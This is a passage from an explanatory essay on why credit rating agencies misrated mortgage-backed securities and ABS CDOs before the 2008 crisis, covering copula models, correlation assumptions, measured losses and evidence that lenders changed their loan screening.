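The pool's expected loss is 2.5% in every row, so a lower score makes the senior tranche riskier only because it makes the bonds more likely to fail together. The method is easy to follow and needs no simulation, but it is crude. With a score of 10, the imaginary pool can lose 5% or 10% of its value but nothing in between. The correlation between the bonds also never appears as a number that an outsider could compare with data.

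### The Gaussian copula tools

The alternative was a family of models that explicitly included correlation. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, trace the first such model in finance to the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek. David X. Li later introduced copula functions, which describe how separate risks move together, from actuarial science. His work gave the family its name, the *Gaussian copula*. The article takes its title from a *Wired* headline that blamed Li's formula for the crash. MacKenzie and Spears consider that claim overstated and stress that the Gaussian copula was never a single model.

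J.P. Morgan helped spread the approach by publishing its own version, CreditMetrics. S&P adopted the method in November 2001 with software called CDO Evaluator. Fitch followed with Vector in July 2003 and Moody's with CDOROM in May 2004. Moody's switched later and less completely than the others because it was committed to its binomial method.

In Vasicek's version, each debt has a hidden score that represents its financial health at the end of the period. The score for debt *i* is:

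*X*i = √*ρ* · *M* + √(1 − *ρ*) · *Z*i

*M* is the state of the economy, which affects every debt in the pool, and *Z*i is luck that affects only debt *i*. Both are random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so *M* = −2 means an economy two standard deviations worse than average. The correlation *ρ* sets how much of the score comes from the economy rather than luck, from none of it when *ρ* is 0 to all of it when *ρ* is 1.

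The debt defaults if its score falls below a threshold. The modeller picks the threshold so that the overall chance of default is *p*, the default probability assigned to the debt's rating. The threshold is Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For *p* = 5%, the threshold is −1.645.

Once *M* is known, the only uncertainty left in each score is *Z*i, so the debts default independently of one another. Rearranging the condition *X*i < Φ⁻¹(*p*) gives the chance that any one of them defaults in an economy of state *M*:

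P(default | *M*) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √*ρ* · *M*) / √(1 − *ρ*))

The *ρ* in this formula is the correlation between hidden scores. The two-bond example earlier used the default correlation, which compares the defaults themselves. For the same pool, *ρ* is larger than the default correlation. With *p* at 5%, a *ρ* of 0.20 corresponds to a default correlation of only about 0.06.

In a very large pool, good and bad luck cancel out, so the share of debts that default is almost exactly P(default | *M*). The pool's losses then depend only on the economy. For the same pool as before, with *p* at 5%, half the money recovered and *ρ* at 0.20, the formula gives:

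| State of the economy (*M*) | Chance of an economy this bad or worse | Share of debts that default | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| −1 | 16% | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 20.1% | 10.0% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 36.7% | 18.4% |

Losses reach 12% when *M* is about −2.27, and the chance of an economy at least that bad is 1.2%. The binomial method happens to give the same probability with a diversity score of 10. Both results depend heavily on one number that describes how much the debts tend to default together.

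The next table repeats the calculation for other values of *ρ*. The third column shows the grade that the tranche would earn on Fitch's corporate default table, converted to a five-year horizon. On that table, an AAA security can have a five-year default probability of at most about 0.1%. The last column shows how much subordination the senior tranche would need to qualify as AAA.

| *ρ* | Chance that losses pass 12% | Grade | Subordination needed for AAA |
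|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.001% | AAA | 8.2% |
| 0.20 | 1.2% | A- | 19.4% |
| 0.40 | 4.1% | BB+ | 33.0% |

The bonds are the same in all three rows, and so is the pool's expected loss of 2.5%. Changing the correlation alone takes the senior tranche from AAA to junk. The share of the pool that a bank can sell as AAA also falls, from about 92% in the first row to 67% in the last.

### What happens when a bank repeats the process

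The formula above covers one round of pooling and tranching, but an ABS CDO involves two. To see how mistakes grow from one round to the next, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting over five years, which earns a BB+ rating, and investors recovered half their money after a default.

Coval and colleagues divided each pool into a junior tranche that absorbed the first 6% of losses, a mezzanine tranche that absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and a senior tranche above that. They graded the tranches against Fitch's table. The mezzanine tranche had a 2.07% chance of losing money and was rated BBB-, while the senior tranche was rated AAA. They then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool, a CDO of CDOs, and cut it at the same two points. The new mezzanine tranche was rated AAA, although the pool consisted entirely of BBB- securities.

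Next, they changed one input at a time to see what an error would do to the grades:

| Security | Original grade | Bond default probability 7.5% instead of 5% | Correlation 0.40 instead of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying bonds | BB+ | BB- | BB+ |
| Mezzanine tranche of a CDO | BBB- | B+ | BB- |
| Mezzanine tranche of the CDO of CDOs | AAA | BBB- | B+ |

When the default probability rose from 5% to 7.5%, the bonds' rating fell by only two notches. The AAA mezzanine tranche of the CDO of CDOs fell by nine, to the lowest investment grade. At a default probability of 10%, that tranche lost half of its expected payments and fell below the lowest rating on the scale. The senior tranche of the CDO of CDOs, which had more protection against losses, kept its AAA rating in all of these cases.

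These correlations are not comparable with those in the one-factor example, because Coval and colleagues used finite pools and a different convention. Their 0.20 behaves like a *ρ* of about 0.04 in the formula above. They chose their inputs for illustration rather than fitting them to a particular market.

They assumed that bonds in different pools were uncorrelated, so a bad result in one pool had no bearing on the other 39. This made the second round look safer. If a weak economy hurt all 40 pools together, which was more realistic for mortgage securities, the mezzanine tranche of the CDO of CDOs would probably not have earned AAA in the first place.

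### The correlations that the agencies chose

The CDO groups had several ways to estimate the correlation between company defaults. They could look at how defaults had clustered in the past. Banks used the correlation between share prices as a substitute. Later, traders could infer default correlation from the prices of standardized CDO tranches. None of these methods worked well for RMBS tranches, because the tranches didn't trade on a public market, very few had defaulted, and no tranched index of them existed until February 2007.

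S&P assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two asset-backed securities of the same type, such as two subprime RMBS, and 0.1 between securities of different types. MacKenzie's sources disagree about how much these figures were based on data. One interviewee said that S&P had tried to estimate the correlations statistically, but that the data were too limited for stable results. S&P already used 0.3 for companies in the same industry, partly because it produced ratings similar to those from the older method of lowering grades in overrepresented industries. If the interviewee is right, S&P based a central assumption about American mortgages on a number it had chosen to keep its corporate ratings consistent.

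Moody's reached a similar figure with a different method. It derived a baseline of 0.22 for subprime RMBS from how often it had upgraded or downgraded asset-backed securities at the same time, then added to it based on judgment, such as 0.1 for two securities issued in the same year. Fitch relied on expert opinion and seems to have used 0.55 for subprime RMBS. However, its model simulated one year at a time and reset every surviving asset each year, which made large clusters of defaults less likely. Its 0.55 may therefore have been no stricter in practice than S&P's 0.3. Fitch also mattered less, because its share of CDO ratings had fallen to about 15% by 2006–2007, while S&P and Moody's each rated between 85% and 95% of all CDOs.

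The assumed correlation of 0.3 between subprime RMBS did not look reckless in 2001. Subprime RMBS then made up only 30% to 40% of a typical ABS CDO, so the correlation between different types of security mattered at least as much. MacKenzie cites one statistical estimate that put the average correlation between losses on pairs of mortgage pools at 0.06 for 1995 to 2002. By 2004, subprime RMBS commonly made up three quarters or more of an ABS CDO, so the 0.3 applied to most pairs of assets in the pool and had become the most important assumption.

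### What fell between the two groups

MacKenzie's main finding is that the two-stage procedure counted diversification twice. The mortgage analysts counted it first, because a pool of loans from across the country is safer than a single loan. The CDO group counted it again, because a pool of RMBS tranches looked safer than a single tranche. Each group used methods that made sense for the securities it knew.

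The second credit was largely undeserved. A corporate bond carries a lot of risk specific to one company, such as a failed product or a dishonest manager, and pooling 100 bonds averages most of it away. An RMBS tranche is already backed by a pool of mortgages, so its remaining risk is mostly that of a national slump, which threatens every other RMBS tranche as well. In the one-factor formula, two very large national mortgage pools of the same quality face the same *M* and therefore suffer the same losses. Their BBB tranches either both fail or both survive, so combining them does not reduce the risk.

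In the typical deal in Hardie and MacKenzie, the BBB tranche of the RMBS sits above a cushion of 1% and is only 3% thick, so it starts to lose money when mortgage losses pass 1% and is worthless at 4%. If every mortgage pool behind a mezzanine ABS CDO loses 4%, the AAA tranches of the RMBS lose nothing and can absorb another 15 percentage points of losses. But all of the BBB tranches are worthless, and the CDO owns nothing else, so its AAA tranches are worthless too. Mortgage losses of just over 2.1% would be enough to reach even the super-senior tranche. Real deals had extra protection from excess spread and overcollateralization, so the actual thresholds were higher, but the AAA tranches of these CDOs were still much more exposed to mortgage losses than the AAA tranches of RMBS.

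An agency could have avoided the problem by analyzing the mortgages underlying the RMBS. It would have had to merge the loan data from every RMBS in the CDO, apply the AAA stress to the combined pool, and trace the effects through each RMBS to the CDO. MacKenzie could not find a case where anyone did this. He thinks most of the BBB tranches would have stopped paying under such a stress, leaving little room for large AAA tranches in the CDO.

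The two-stage method avoided some practical problems. Intex, the main software for tracing cash through these deals, held a separate file on the structure of each one. It ran very slowly when CDOs held tranches of other CDOs, as many ABS CDOs did. CDO managers could also replace assets after a deal closed. Without the two-stage method, each replacement would have meant starting the analysis again, but with it an analyst only had to enter the new asset's rating.

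The agencies did analyse the underlying assets of one very similar product, the CDO-squared, which is a CDO built from tranches of corporate CDOs. The CDO groups handled both layers. They merged the underlying companies into a single pool and applied their copula software to it, so diversification counted only once. They could also see when the same company appeared in several of the CDOs. This method made CDO-squareds less profitable to build, and the market for them stayed far smaller. MacKenzie takes the contrast as evidence that the division of labour mattered independently of the agencies' interest in fees. I find that persuasive, although merging lists of companies is also much easier than merging many pools of mortgages.

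Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency tried to look through ABS CDOs as well, out of curiosity. They applied Vasicek's model to pools of mortgages, using a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 that fitted the typical ratings of RMBS tranches. They then simulated losses and recorded how often the BBB tranches of different deals failed together. The correlation between those tranches was around 0.8, while S&P and Moody's were using about 0.3. The specialists never wrote up the result because they considered their method simplistic and rating ABS CDOs was not their job at the time.

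This account rests on what participants later told MacKenzie, and there is no published analysis to check it against. But under the one-factor formula, one would expect a very high correlation for large national pools. Another interviewee told him that even a correlation of 0.5 would have made mezzanine ABS CDOs uneconomic.

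## How wrong were the ratings?

Estimates of the failure range from a catastrophe to a modest error, partly because they measure different things. A *downgrade* is an agency's revision of its own forecast. A *default*, often called an impairment for structured securities, is a missed payment or a write-off of any size. *Loss of principal* is the share of the original investment that holders never recover. *Market price* is what a buyer will pay today, and it can fall because buyers expect losses or because they are short of cash.

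Suppose an investor buys an AAA mortgage tranche for $100. In 2008 its price falls to $40, and the agency cuts its rating to B. In 2011 losses on the mortgages reach the tranche and wipe out $2 of principal, but the investor eventually gets the other $98 back. The security has suffered a severe downgrade, a default, a 2% loss of principal and a 60% fall in price. S&P's ratings measure the likelihood of default, so by that standard the AAA rating failed outright. Moody's ratings measure expected loss, so the size of the loss matters too. Neither agency forecasts prices, although the price would have mattered most to an investor who had to sell in 2008.

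### Downgrades

The best-known figure comes from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated Aaa in 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted downgrades across everything in structured finance that Moody's rated. Between January 2007 and September 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, and nearly a third of them had been Aaa. Securities backed by home-equity loans or first mortgages accounted for 64% of the downgrades. (The market filed most subprime mortgages under "home equity", because subprime borrowers had traditionally used such loans to consolidate other debts.)

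The number of structured downgrades rose eightfold in 2007, from 986 to 8,109. Even so, Moody's cut a smaller share of its structured tranches that year (7.2%) than of its corporate bonds (11.2%). But the structured downgrades were much larger, averaging 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in the first nine months of 2008, compared with 1.4 and 2.2 for corporate bonds. Even in 2002, when Moody's downgraded 30% of corporate bonds, the average cut was 1.8 notches.

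By September 2008, 19,421 structured tranches had fallen at least eight notches, the distance from Aaa to Baa2. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that 86% of these were issued in 2006 or later and that 19% had started at Aaa. A cut that large within two years of issue suggests that the original grade was badly wrong, whereas a typical corporate downgrade was a small adjustment to a company's changing prospects.

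A downgrade is only a new forecast, which can also be wrong. Investors' losses have to be measured from the payments they actually received.

### Losses on mortgage securities

Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, measured losses on almost the whole market in residential mortgage-backed securities without government backing. They used monthly payment and loss data from Bloomberg to follow securities issued up to 2008 until the end of 2013. AAA securities made up $4.4 trillion of the $5.0 trillion total and lost 2.2% of their principal on average (the paper's abstract gives 2.3%). The AAA tranches of subprime pools lost only 0.42%.

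The AAA tranches of Alt-A pools did much worse, losing 6.5%. Alt-A loans fall between prime and subprime, often because the borrower's paperwork is incomplete. Losses were higher still in the lower grades, at 33% for AA securities, 39% for A and 47% for BBB. Across all grades, losses totaled $314 billion, or 6.3%.

These averages include many securities from before the worst of the boom. AAA securities issued before 2003 lost almost nothing, and those from 2003 to 2005 lost 0.3%, but those from 2006 to 2008 lost 4.8%. The estimates by Ospina and Uhlig imply these losses for the last group:

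| Original grade | Prime | Alt-A | Subprime |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 2.6% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| AA | 61% | 88% | 63% |
| A | 33% | 82% | 77% |
| BBB | 32% | 61% | 87% |

Investors who bought AA securities in these years lost most of their money, whatever type of loan backed them. Among prime and Alt-A securities, AA did worse than BBB. This can't happen within a single deal, because the BBB tranche absorbs losses first. The AA securities must therefore have come disproportionately from worse deals, which means the agencies had failed to tell good pools of loans from bad ones.

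Lenders made the loans behind later securities at the top of the housing market, which may partly explain why those securities did worse. Ospina and Uhlig compared securities backed by mortgages in different states and found that each additional 1% fall in house prices between 2006 and 2009 raised losses by about 0.5% of principal. But when they allowed for house prices, later securities still did worse, so they concluded that the agencies had probably lowered their standards as well.

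### Losses on ABS CDOs

Losses on CDOs built from mortgage securities were large on any reading of the evidence. Cordell, Huang and Williams (*Collateral Damage*, 2012) identified 727 publicly traded ABS CDOs that banks issued between 1999 and 2007, worth $641 billion. They projected write-downs of $420 billion, or 65%. The average senior AAA tranche would lose 55% of its principal, and the average junior AAA tranche 80%. At every grade below AAA, the average projected loss was above 90%.

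The dollar totals give a similar result to the averages per tranche, which can mislead if the small tranches do worst. AAA tranches made up about $536 billion of the $641 billion. Even if the lower tranches lost everything, the AAA tranches would still account for about $314 billion of the projected write-downs, or 59% of their value. That is more than three times the dollar loss on all AAA RMBS, from a market about an eighth of the size.

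Losses again varied widely with the date of issue. Senior AAA tranches from 1999 and 2000 lost 4% on average, while those from 2007 lost 76%.

The $420 billion is partly a forecast. By March 2011, 71% of the write-downs had occurred. Cordell and colleagues estimated the rest from what the remaining assets would sell for, using models and market prices that may have understated their value. Even if every remaining asset had been repaid in full, the loss would still have been about $296 billion, or 46% of the amount issued. Some of that loss was permanent only because investors liquidated CDOs at crisis prices.

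Earlier loss estimates had been too low. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund put losses on ABS CDOs at $290 billion, according to MacKenzie. Cordell and colleagues put losses on senior AAA tranches of mezzanine CDOs from 2006 and 2007 at over 70%, whereas the early-2008 study they use for comparison had forecast 43%.

MacKenzie tracks the failures through "events of default". In a typical contract, such an event occurs when the value of the CDO's assets falls below the face value of the tranches that started at AAA. The most senior investors can then take control and divert all the cash to themselves. Around 30% of ABS CDOs issued in 2005 had an event of default, as did over 70% of those issued in the second half of 2006.

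Cordell and colleagues found no significant difference in losses between AAA tranches rated only by Moody's and S&P and those rated by all three agencies, as one would expect if the agencies used similar models and made the same mistakes.

### Prices

Prices fell well before most of the losses arrived. Traders followed the ABX indexes, which tracked the cost of insuring subprime securities against default. On 25 September 2008, ten days after Lehman Brothers failed, the three newest indexes for A-rated securities stood at 7 to 9 cents on the dollar and the BBB indexes at 5 to 6 cents, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz. A-rated subprime securities from 2006 to 2008 went on to lose 77%, and BBB-rated ones 87%, so the prices were pessimistic but not unreasonable.

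Ospina and Uhlig cite research that found no reasonable assumption about mortgage defaults could explain how low the AAA indexes fell. Fear, forced selling and a shortage of buyers probably explain part of the remaining decline.

The table sets the measures side by side.

| Measure | Securities | Issued | Measured to | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrade | Mortgage securities rated Aaa by Moody's | 2006 | January 2011 | 83% downgraded | Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission |
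| Default | AAA RMBS | up to 2008 | December 2013 | 28% lost some principal | Ospina and Uhlig |
| Default | ABS CDOs | second half of 2006 | 2011 | over 70% had an event of default | MacKenzie |
| Loss of principal | AAA RMBS | up to 2008 | December 2013 | 2.2% | Ospina and Uhlig |
| Loss of principal | AAA subprime RMBS | up to 2008 | December 2013 | 0.42% | Ospina and Uhlig |
| Loss of principal | BBB RMBS | up to 2008 | December 2013 | 47% | Ospina and Uhlig |
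| Loss, partly projected | Senior AAA tranches of ABS CDOs | 1999–2007 | March 2011 | 55% | Cordell and colleagues |
| Loss, partly projected | Junior AAA tranches of ABS CDOs | 1999–2007 | March 2011 | 80% | Cordell and colleagues |
| Market price | A-rated subprime RMBS | 2006–2007 | September 2008 | 7–9 cents on the dollar | Benmelech and Dlugosz |

### How AAA subprime tranches survived while CDOs built on subprime failed

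AAA subprime securities lost less than 1%, while AAA securities built from other subprime securities lost more than half their value. The losses differed so much because the two types depended on different parts of the same mortgage pools, as in the typical deal described earlier.

Cordell and colleagues found that in the average subprime deal, the AAA tranches lost nothing until losses passed 23% of the pool, while the BBB tranches were wiped out by the time losses reached 8%. In Ospina and Uhlig's data, subprime securities as a whole lost 10% of their principal, which would wipe out the typical BBB tranche without reaching the AAA tranche.

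ABS CDOs held mainly the subprime tranches that failed. By value, CDOs took up 83% of all BBB subprime securities, but their AAA subprime holdings equalled only about 1% of the amount issued.

The difference in cushions also explains why subprime AAA did better than Alt-A AAA. The average AAA tranche backed by prime or Alt-A loans had a cushion of only about 6%, and Alt-A securities as a whole lost 10.9%. The mortgage analysts had required a large cushion for subprime loans but too small a one for Alt-A loans, which looked safer.

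The projected CDO losses of $420 billion exceed the $314 billion lost on all the RMBS in the study by Ospina and Uhlig. Credit default swaps account for much of the excess. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee to another, which promises to compensate it if a named bond fails. A CDO could collect these fees instead of buying the bond, so many CDOs could take on the risk of the same security. Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 BBB subprime securities, worth $64 billion, appeared in CDOs 36,901 times and made up $140 billion of CDO assets.

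When such a bond failed, the CDO's investors lost money and the protection buyer gained the same amount. The swaps therefore multiplied CDO investors' losses without adding to the losses on the mortgages themselves. CDOs also held tranches of other CDOs, so a single loss could appear in the total more than once. Adding the RMBS and CDO figures together would therefore be a mistake.

### Was the misrating modest?

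Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the misrating of AAA mortgage securities was modest, and they question whether bad RMBS ratings were a major cause of the crisis. They have a good case against the popular story that AAA subprime securities became worthless. Investors who bought AAA RMBS and held them earned 2.4% to 3.3% a year, depending on what the unpaid principal was worth at the end of 2013. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 3% to 4% in 2008. Buyers of AA securities lost 6% to 8% a year.

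They base the word "modest" on two tests. In one, they gave each security the rating that its actual loss would have justified on Moody's table of expected losses. About 75% of AAA securities kept their grade, and about a quarter did not perform as AAA. This test is lenient, because most BBB bonds also repay in full in ordinary times, and that doesn't mean they deserved AAA.

Ospina and Uhlig also tested whether better use of the available data, such as borrowers' credit scores, would have changed the ranking. With hindsight, they could identify 40% to 50% of AAA securities as more likely than the average AA security to suffer any loss, but at most 3% as more likely to suffer a loss above 10%. The result supports the distinction between AAA and lower ratings, but not the distinctions among those lower ratings, because about 70% of AA securities looked riskier than the average A security whatever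 the loss threshold.

They admit that a 2.2% loss is far too high for AAA and would be more normal for BBB, and they call it acceptable only in comparison with the usual account of the crisis. But a rating should be judged against the loss it implied. Moody's benchmark table gives an average ten-year loss of 0.0055% for AAA securities, so the actual loss was 400 times as high.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the benchmark averages over good and bad decades and these securities all went through the same crash. One can correct for this by asking how rare such a crash would have to be for the benchmark to be right. Suppose that mortgage securities lose nothing in ordinary decades and, in a crash, lose what they lost after 2007:

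| Grade | Moody's ten-year benchmark loss | Actual loss | Benchmark holds if a crash comes once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.0055% | 2.2% | 4,000 years |
| AA | 0.22% | 33.1% | 1,500 years |
| BBB | 3.35% (for BBB-) | 46.9% | 140 years |

The BBB grade may not have been far off for the market as a whole, despite the terrible losses, because it would be accurate if such a crash came once in 140 years, which is a defensible guess. The AAA grade would be accurate only if a crash came once in 4,000 years, which is implausible given that American house prices had also collapsed during the Great Depression. Even the 0.42% loss on subprime AAA would fit the grade only if a crash came once in about 760 years. AAA was therefore the worst-calibrated grade, although its losses were the smallest. Moody's would object that it uses these benchmarks for modelling and does not promise to meet them, but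 they are the clearest statement of what it meant by AAA.

Governments also limited the damage. MacKenzie argues that without massive intervention the losses would probably have led to a catastrophe on the scale of the Great Depression. More people would then have lost their jobs and defaulted on their mortgages. An agency can fairly say that it forecasts repayment, whatever the reason for it, but AAA tranches that survived in a rescued economy might not have survived without the rescue.

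MacKenzie, however, notes that American mortgage defaults came close to the level assumed in S&P's AAA stress scenario, and that only a few AAA subprime tranches had defaulted by the time he wrote. The mortgage analysts had set out to build subprime tranches that could survive defaults near that level, and they largely succeeded.

The ratings of ABS CDOs have no similar defence. In early 2007, forecasters expected subprime pools to lose 3% to 5%. Cordell and colleagues calculate that losses of only 1.5 to 2.5 times the forecast could make a mezzanine CDO worthless, while a AAA subprime tranche could survive losses of 5 to 8 times the forecast. Rating those CDOs AAA was therefore a serious mistake even before anyone knew how deep the crash would be.

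### Companies and CLOs in the same crisis

Corporate defaults also rose during the recession. In S&P's data, about 0.4% of investment-grade companies defaulted in 2008 and 0.3% in 2009, roughly three to four times the 1981–2006 average of 0.11% a year. Almost 10% of speculative-grade companies defaulted in 2009. Some failures embarrassed the agencies, including that of Lehman Brothers, which S&P rated A until shortly before its bankruptcy. But still no company had defaulted within a year of holding a AAA rating. Investors who relied on the corporate record would have seen more defaults than they expected, but not hundreds of times more.

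CLOs are an even more useful comparison, because the agencies' CDO groups rated them with much the same models they used for ABS CDOs. The agencies downgraded many CLO tranches in 2009, but S&P has recorded no default on a CLO tranche it originally rated AAA. Pooling, tranching and the Gaussian copula were therefore not enough to cause a collapse when the underlying assets were corporate loans.

The mortgage ratings still distinguished safer securities from riskier ones to some extent. RMBS rated below AAA made up 11% of the principal and took 70% of the losses. If each dollar of principal is treated as a company that either fails or survives, Ospina and Uhlig's totals for each grade give a Gini ratio of about 63%, compared with S&P's long-run seven-year average of 69% for companies. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and the mortgage ratings had a built-in advantage because the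 order in which tranches absorb losses guarantees much of the ranking. In ABS CDOs, ratings below AAA barely distinguished between tranches, since AA, A and BBB tranches all lost between 91% and 93% on average.

Investors using only a rank-order test could therefore have judged the RMBS ratings nearly as good as the corporate ones, even though AA mortgage securities lost a third of their value. The ratings were wrong mainly about how much risk each letter represented, and that amount differed between markets. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund (2017), in *Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes*, compared about three decades of Moody's ratings and found that structured products did worse than corporate bonds with the same letter, while US state and city bonds did better.

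## Why did the models fail on the new securities?

An agency that took no money from issuers and wanted only to be accurate could still have rated these securities badly. It might have fitted its models to years when house prices only rose, or to loans that lenders had made more carefully than the new ones. Its data might have covered too few years to include a bad year. An AAA rating might even have implied more precision than any data could support. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

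### Rising house prices

House prices matter to a mortgage model because a struggling borrower whose house has gained value can sell it and repay the loan, or refinance. Without that gain, neither may be possible. Asset Securitization Report's *Examining HPA and RMBS Default Rates* describes this happening to the subprime loans of 2006. In the parts of California where these loans were concentrated, prices grew by only 0.2% during 2006. That stall was enough to make the 2006 loans default much more often than earlier loans had at a similar age.

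On a conference call on 22 March 2007, Fitch said that its rating model depended on rising house prices. Robert Rodriguez of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors recounted the call in a speech that June, reprinted in GuruFocus' *Robert Rodriguez a speech we all should have listened to*. When one of his colleagues asked what drove the model, Fitch named borrowers' FICO scores and house price growth in the low to mid single digits, as in the previous 50 years. Asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time, Fitch replied that the model would start to break down. A longer extract, in Wenxuecity's *Absence of Fear*, adds that the models would break down if prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period. By July the blog Naked Capitalism (2007) was calling the exchange a "bombshell".

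This is an investor's account rather than a transcript, and "break down" is vague, since a model can lose accuracy without every AAA tranche failing. But house prices had peaked the year before, so Fitch was describing conditions that had already begun. S&P linked its AAA rating to surviving something like the Great Depression. It is hard to see how any agency could meet such a standard with a model that would break if prices fell 2%.

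Lenders had spread their mortgage pools across the country to protect them from local slumps. Econbrowser's *New research on the causes of the housing boom and bust* reports a 2007 study by Marco Del Negro and Christopher Otrok, who split the rise in each state's house prices into national and local parts. Prices rose at very different rates across states between 2001 and 2005, but the study attributed much of the increase to a single national factor. If prices had risen everywhere for the same reason, they could also fall together, and spreading loans across states would then give little protection.

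According to *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), Gerardi, Lehnert, Sherlund and Willen (2008) found that market participants could have predicted how strongly foreclosures would respond to a fall in house prices. However, analysts' reports suggest that they considered such a fall unlikely.

That is a reasonable defence of a BBB rating, but a weak one for AAA. Fitch's table allowed an AAA security a 0.19% chance of default over ten years. If a nationwide fall in prices would cause a tranche to default, and had even a 5% chance in that time, the tranche could not be AAA. To give a tranche that rating, an agency therefore needed to believe that a national fall was extremely unlikely or that the tranche would survive it.

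By February 2008, Fitch had come to blame risky mortgages as well as falling house prices. In a statement quoted in Calculated Risk's *Fitch Concerned About Borrowers Walking* (2008), it said that the shrinking mortgage market had helped make house prices fall faster and further, and had left many borrowers unable to avoid foreclosure by selling or refinancing. But it attributed the very high early defaults on 2007 loans largely to risky types of mortgage, including "piggy-back" second mortgages and loans for which borrowers stated their income without proving it. Fitch considered many of these loans poorly underwritten and open to fraud.

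### Lenders changed how they made loans

Rajan and colleagues argue that the growth of securitization changed what a given credit score meant. They distinguish between hard and soft information. *Hard information* is anything an outsider can verify, such as a credit score or the loan's size relative to the house's value. *Soft information* is what a loan officer can learn but not easily prove, for example that a borrower may soon lose her job or that an appraiser has overvalued the house.

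A lender has good reason to collect soft information on loans it keeps, because it bears the losses. When it sells loans, the price depends only on hard information, so collecting anything else costs money without raising the price.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want the same size of loan. Eighty have a 5% chance of default, and 20 have a 40% chance. A lender that plans to keep the loans interviews everyone and rejects the 20 risky applicants. In a model fitted to these loans, the score corresponds to a 5% default rate. Later the lender starts to sell its loans, stops interviewing and lends to all 100. The default rate rises to 12%, but the model still predicts 5% because none of its inputs have changed. More data from the earlier period would only make the wrong prediction look more certain.

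This is an example of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a statistical relationship may stop holding when people's incentives change.

To test the idea, Rajan and colleagues used data on securitized subprime loans made between 1997 and 2006, when the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized rose from about 30% to almost 85%. They fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when the share averaged about 35%. The model used the kind of hard information found in S&P's LEVELS model, including the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate and level of documentation. They then used their model to predict which loans made from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years.

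The model predicted too few defaults in every year, and the error grew as securitization increased. Among loans made in 2004, it predicted that about 6.1% would default, but 13.9% did. Falling house prices cannot explain that gap, because the national Case-Shiller index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, after the two-year test of the 2004 loans had ended.

House prices did matter for later loans. Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year to include more recent loans, then added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan. The table shows how far the predicted default rate fell short of the actual rate.

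| Model | Shortfall for 2005 loans | Shortfall for 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
| Refitted each year | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Refitted each year and given future house prices | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

For the 2006 loans, using newer data removed 10.4 points of the error, and adding future house prices removed another 9.0. The remaining 6.1 points are a cautious estimate of what a real forecaster would have missed for other reasons. Nobody in 2006 knew how house prices would move, and the refitted model also used two-year outcomes for 2005 loans, which nobody could have known until the end of 2007.

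The errors also followed the pattern the theory predicts. They were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information is most useful. From 2003, they were also larger for loans with little documentation than for fully documented ones. Local house prices are unlikely to explain this second difference, because both kinds of loan were concentrated in largely the same zip codes.

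Rajan and colleagues also ran a placebo test within the period of low securitization. They fitted a model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and used it to predict defaults on those from 1999, then did the same for 2000 with one more year of data. The average error was close to zero. The model therefore worked on new loans as long as lenders' incentives stayed roughly the same.

Interest rates provide more direct evidence that lending changed. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained only about 3% of the variation in borrowers' rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were relying far more on hard information. In the published version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) describe the same change as lenders setting rates only on what they report to investors and ignoring everything else that affects credit risk.

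The evidence fits two rival explanations poorly. The first is that securitization made funding cheaper, so lenders could profitably accept riskier borrowers. Lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, and interest rates would have varied more among people with the same credit score, but rates became more similar, especially at low scores. The second is that borrowers learned to inflate their scores. The scores should then have dropped again soon after the loan, particularly among low-scoring borrowers, but such drops were more common among high-scoring ones.

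The evidence is indirect. Soft information is by definition missing from the data, and Rajan and colleagues did not know how many loans each lender sold. Other changes over the same years, such as increasingly risky loan terms, could account for some of the error. The placebo test covers only two calm years. Even so, the results make it hard to attribute all of the error to house prices.

Some of the decline was visible at the time. The share of loans with little or no documentation rose from about 25% in 1997 to 45% in 2006, and borrowers made smaller down payments. Demyanyk and Van Hemert, in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, also found that loan quality had worsened for years before the crisis. Yet the average credit score rose from 611 to 636 between 1997 and 2006, so anyone who relied mainly on scores would have thought borrowers were getting safer.

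The agencies do not seem to have corrected for the problem in time. For pools of 2005 and 2006 loans, Rajan and colleagues found a weak relationship at best between the size of their model's errors and the protection beneath each pool's AAA tranches. Pools with worse hidden risks therefore did not get noticeably more protection. In November 2007, S&P changed LEVELS to predict about 60% more defaults on loans without documentation.

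### CDOs collected the worst securities in each grade

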